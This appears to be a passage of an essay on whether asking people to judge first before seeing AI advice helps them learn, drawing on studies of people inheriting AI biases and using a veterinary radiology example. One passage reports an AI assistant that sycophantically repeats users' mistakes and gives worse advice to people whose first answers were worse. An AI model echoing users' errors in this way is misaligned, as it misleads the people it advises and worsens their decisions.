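If people can stop using a tool, a survey of those who remain will make it look more popular than it is. Suppose 100 radiologists try a tool that makes them judge first, and 40 stop using it. The 60 who stay give it an average of 4 out of 5, and the 40 who left would have given it 2. The average for all 100 is 3.2, but a survey of current users would show an average of 4. Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way if the people the tool helped least stop using it.

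### Useful effort and plain delay

A step that people dislike can still be useful, as the physics students' test scores show, but designers can't treat complaints as a sign that a step is working. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a short video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. The awkward delivery made the lecture feel worse and led people to expect to remember less, but both groups remembered the same amount.

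A radiologist might find it equally annoying to judge before seeing the AI's answer or simply to wait for it. Judging first could help if she uses the time to examine the heart, while waiting could be pointless if she spends the time checking her email. A designer therefore can't tell from a satisfaction survey which step is worth keeping.

A fair test would randomly assign people to see the advice immediately, to wait for it, or to give their own answer first. The wait should last about as long as people usually take to answer. If waiting and answering first both improved results by the same amount, the extra time would probably be responsible. If only answering first helped, the benefit would more likely come from having to answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested both a 30-second wait and judging first, but with too few people to distinguish their effects.

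The researchers would also need to check whether people were really trying. They could compare the first answers with those of people who have no AI. If the first answers were much less accurate, people would probably be entering something just to see the advice. Very short response times could also suggest this, although an expert may need only a few seconds for an easy image. Asking people to briefly explain their first answer would give more direct evidence, but it would add work and might change how they think about the case.

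Researchers should ask about effort and annoyance separately, since someone can find the first attempt tiring but worthwhile, or easy but irritating. They should also record how often people skip the attempt or abandon the tool, and keep those people in the results. To find out whether the effort was worth it, they would still need to measure how people respond to right and wrong advice, and how well they do later without the AI.

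## Where does the comparison between teaching and AI advice break down?

The comparison breaks down in seven places. The most serious is that a teacher's correction is right, while an AI's may be wrong. People can learn an AI's mistakes and keep making them when they work without it. The comparison holds up best in training, where someone can check the AI's answers and explain them.

### When the correction is wrong

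In experiments on trying first, the answer students see afterwards is correct. A student who invents a bad formula for consistency can conclude from the teacher's formula that hers was wrong. When a radiologist and an AI disagree about a patient's heart, she knows that one of them is wrong but not which one.

The memory benefit of guessing doesn't seem to depend on the answer being true. "Mammal" was paired with "whale" only because an experimenter chose it, and guessing first also helped people remember details of a fictional war. If guessing first helps people remember whatever they see next, it could also help them remember an AI's mistakes.

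Suppose a trainee radiologist looks at a dog's chest X-ray and enters "no" for an enlarged heart. The AI then estimates a 72% likelihood of enlargement and marks a slight bulge on the edge of the heart. She looks again, sees the bulge and changes her answer. Bulges like this always mean an enlarged heart in one version of the case and never do in the other.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
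| Her first answer | "No" | "No" |
| What she sees next | 72%, with the bulge marked | 72%, with the bulge marked |
| Her final answer | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| What she learns | This bulge means an enlarged heart | This bulge means an enlarged heart |
| The dog's heart | Enlarged | Normal |
| The next ten dogs with this bulge, read without AI | She finds ten enlarged hearts | She reports ten normal hearts as enlarged |

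She sees and does the same things in both versions, so she can't tell from the procedure which lesson she has had. Even if the AI's percentages are accurate, 28 of every 100 hearts it rates as 72% likely to be abnormal will be normal.

### People who learned an AI's mistakes

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people carry an AI's errors into their later work. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. The instructions specified which colour had to be in the majority for a patient to have the disease. A simulated AI correctly diagnosed 50 of 60 samples but misdiagnosed the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

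In the second experiment, 100 people had the AI's advice for all 60 samples and 99 worked alone. Everyone then classified 25 new samples without AI. People who had used the AI misjudged 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for those who had always worked alone.

Some of the new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. The AI had never given advice on samples like these. People who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its mistake 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who hadn't. The AI users seem to have learned a slightly wrong rule and applied it to new cases.

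Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, found a larger effect with 86 medical students. Students who had used the AI went on to get 26% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 1% for those who had not used it. On the samples where the AI had been right, students who had used it made almost no errors, while the others got 2% wrong. Correct advice therefore also seems to have had a lasting benefit, though the task was so easy that any benefit had to be small.

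A simple warning may reduce people's errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In one experiment, participants who had read the warning later made errors on about 14% of the relevant samples, compared with 28% for those who hadn't.

| Errors on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong | While using the AI | Later, without it | People who never used it |
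|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, with warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

The difference between 24% and 15% could be due to chance, but both experiments point the same way.

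These studies come close to a worst case. The AI made the same mistake every time, which is easier to pick up as a rule than scattered errors. The final test also came immediately, so we don't know whether people would still make the mistake a week later. Some people may have repeated it because they had stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again. That explanation is less convincing for the evenly split samples, where looking closely couldn't reveal a right answer.

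### Does a first answer protect people?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Agudo and colleagues gave wrong advice either before or after people made their own judgment, but had no later test without AI. Gajos and Mamykina did test people later, but their simulated AI was always right.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment (2023), 99 people classified 40 samples alone before using the AI for another 40. Vicente and Matute expected the practice to protect them from the AI's mistakes. When working alone, these participants misjudged 7% of the 40/60 samples. With the AI, they misjudged 37%, the same rate as people who had used it from the start. About four in five participants across the experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

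Practising alone for a while is different from judging each case before seeing the AI's answer, though. Once these people had the AI, its answer appeared beside every sample and they could copy it.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people predicted a risk in every case before they could see an algorithm's assessment. Those who always saw the assessment gradually began to imitate the algorithm in their first predictions. So a first answer given before seeing advice on that case may still reflect advice on earlier ones. This influence isn't necessarily harmful, since imitating a good algorithm could make people more accurate.

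Judging first could either protect a trainee from wrong AI advice or make that advice more harmful. If she has noted why the heart looks normal, she may be quicker to see that the AI's reason is weak. But people are especially good at remembering corrections to answers they were sure of, so if she was confident and right, she might remember the AI's false correction particularly well.

The subject probably matters too. People can check some of the steps in a faulty maths explanation, but a trainee given an X-ray marked without explanation has no steps to check.

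### Later skill or today's patient

Teachers can let students fail because a bad formula for comparing football strikers does no harm, and they judge the lesson by what students can do afterwards. A decision aid has to help with the dog in the clinic now. Buçinca and colleagues similarly warn in their paper on contrastive explanations that friction acceptable in education may not suit real decisions.

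Good performance can also hide a lack of learning. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of people who rarely exercise. The only evidence is a trial with trained athletes, so an AI correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. Someone who copies that answer is right, but hasn't learned to ask whether a trial studied the people the claim is about.

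In Trattner's simulations of people using an AI they believed was always right, those who were more accurate during practice tended to be less accurate 90 days later, because they had been copying the AI. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and Trattner has not yet tested it on real people.

A clinic could reasonably accept slower work now to get better radiologists later. But the classroom evidence can't show that this is worthwhile, because the students' mistakes harmed no one. The clinic can avoid much of the problem by having trainees practise on old X-rays.

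### Deciding whether to change the answer

In a productive-failure lesson, the teacher expects students to give up their own formulas for the correct one, so a student who usually kept hers would have missed the point. A radiologist has to decide each time whether to give up her answer. In most experiments radiologists rarely did, and keeping an answer may be wrong for one dog and right for the next.

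Having to decide whether to accept the AI's advice may also get in the way of learning. In Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment, people who chose a meal before seeing the AI's advice did not learn from its explanations. But people did learn from such explanations when the screen showed whether their choice was correct, instead of a recommendation they could accept or reject.

In both cases, people had made an attempt and then seen a true explanation, so those two things weren't enough.

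Some people may have skipped the explanation once they had a recommendation. Others may have taken it less seriously because the instructions said the AI could be wrong. Either would be a problem for a radiologist using AI advice.

### Explaining the mistake

A teacher can show students where their attempts fell short, but an AI's 72% can't do that for a radiologist.

A better explanation could help, but people may not need to answer first to get one. Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations in a task about recommending exercises. These explanations relied on a prediction of the person's likely mistake. Another group entered their own choice first, and the software compared its recommendation with that choice.

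These two groups did not differ significantly in learning or decision accuracy. People who did not have to answer first felt more competent and more in control. The experiment could have missed a small benefit of answering first, and predicting a likely mistake is probably harder with X-rays than with exercise. Still, when many people make the same mistake, a good explanation of it may matter more than having them record it.

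A chatbot is more like a teacher than a screen showing 72% is, because it can respond to a person's reasoning. But it may also adopt the person's mistakes. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied people who did a survival ranking task with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to give better advice to people whose first rankings were better. When its advice repeated more of a person's mistakes, that person's final ranking tended to be worse.

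These are correlations, so some of the pattern may come from mistakes that people and the AI would both have made anyway. But the pattern points to a difficulty in making AI advice more like teaching, because an AI has to know a trainee's answer to explain her mistake. It would need to settle on its own answer before seeing hers.

### Beginners and experts

Most students in the productive-failure studies were learning something new, but an experienced radiologist who tries first may have no gap in her knowledge to discover. Even among students, knowing more doesn't always make trying first more useful, as shown by the biochemistry students who did better when the lesson came first.

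In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy much more among inexperienced radiologists than among very experienced ones. The people who stand to learn most from trying first and being corrected may also be the easiest to mislead. Trainees therefore need someone to check the AI's corrections more than experts do.

The medical students in Vicente and colleagues' study followed the wrong advice about as often as members of the public had. We can infer little about medical expertise from this, because the task, comparing two colours, required no medical knowledge.

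### Hundreds of corrections a day

Kapur and Roll recommend productive failure for only a few big ideas a semester, while each radiologist in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment gave 1,320 yes-or-no answers. Nobody can explore several approaches to that many questions, so most first answers will be quick judgments.

Repetition also gives people more chances to pick up an AI's biases. In the 2023 experiments by Vicente and Matute, people who started with the AI followed its wrong advice more often as they went on. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased across several kinds of task.

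One of the better arguments for recording first answers is that a rise in disagreement can reveal a fault in the AI. This argument is weaker if radiologists gradually pick up the AI's habits, because they will then disagree with it less even when it hasn't improved. A clinic that relies on this check would also need to compare some answers with ultrasound results, or with the answers of radiologists who don't use the AI.

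One alternative is to give less advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* describes a system trained to show the algorithm's assessment when it was likely to be better than the person's first prediction, and to withhold advice that was likely to mislead. The person still has to answer first, but mainly so that the system can determine whether to give advice.

### When nobody finds out who was right

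A maths teacher can mark a test to see which answers were right, but a veterinary radiologist often never learns whether a dog's heart was enlarged. The results she does get are not a fair sample, because vets are more likely to order an ultrasound scan when she reports an enlarged heart than when she reports a normal one.

Suppose the AI wrongly teaches her that a certain bulge is a sign of disease. She reports enlarged hearts, the vets order scans, and she soon learns from the results that she was wrong. If the AI instead wrongly teaches her that the bulge is harmless, she reports normal hearts and nobody orders a scan, so she may go on missing sick dogs for years.

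Similarly, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether he would have come to court. In both cases, people get the least feedback on decisions that stop anyone from checking further. Asking them to judge before seeing AI advice doesn't provide that feedback. The clinic could get some by scanning a small random sample of the dogs whose hearts seem normal, although owners might object to the cost.

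### What is left of the comparison?

Much of the comparison still holds in training. Suppose a clinic has old X-rays of dogs whose hearts a vet later examined with ultrasound. A trainee reads one, enters her answer and marks the evidence for it. The software then shows the ultrasound result and a supervisor-checked explanation of her mistake. No dog is waiting for a diagnosis, and the supervisor can choose a few X-rays that illustrate one idea.

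Trattner limits the theory to settings where people get a correct explanation from a source other than the AI after every answer. The theory doesn't cover practice without correct feedback, everyday oversight of AI, or what happens to skills people already have. An experienced radiologist usually works under those conditions.

The attempt also has to involve the thinking that the trainee needs to learn. Trattner suggests asking which change to the sports drink trial would alter the conclusion. Copying the AI's verdict won't answer that, so the person has to think about who took part. A supervisor could similarly ask the trainee what difference in the X-ray would change her answer.

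It is therefore more defensible to claim that people still learning to make a certain kind of judgment may learn more from AI advice if they try first. They need to use the relevant reasoning in their attempt and then see a correct explanation of where it went wrong. The expected benefit is better work later without the AI. Whether answering first helps a veterinary radiologist with the current case is a separate question.

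Kumar and colleagues' maths experiment best supports this version. The main reason for caution is Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, in which answering first did not clearly help people learn more.
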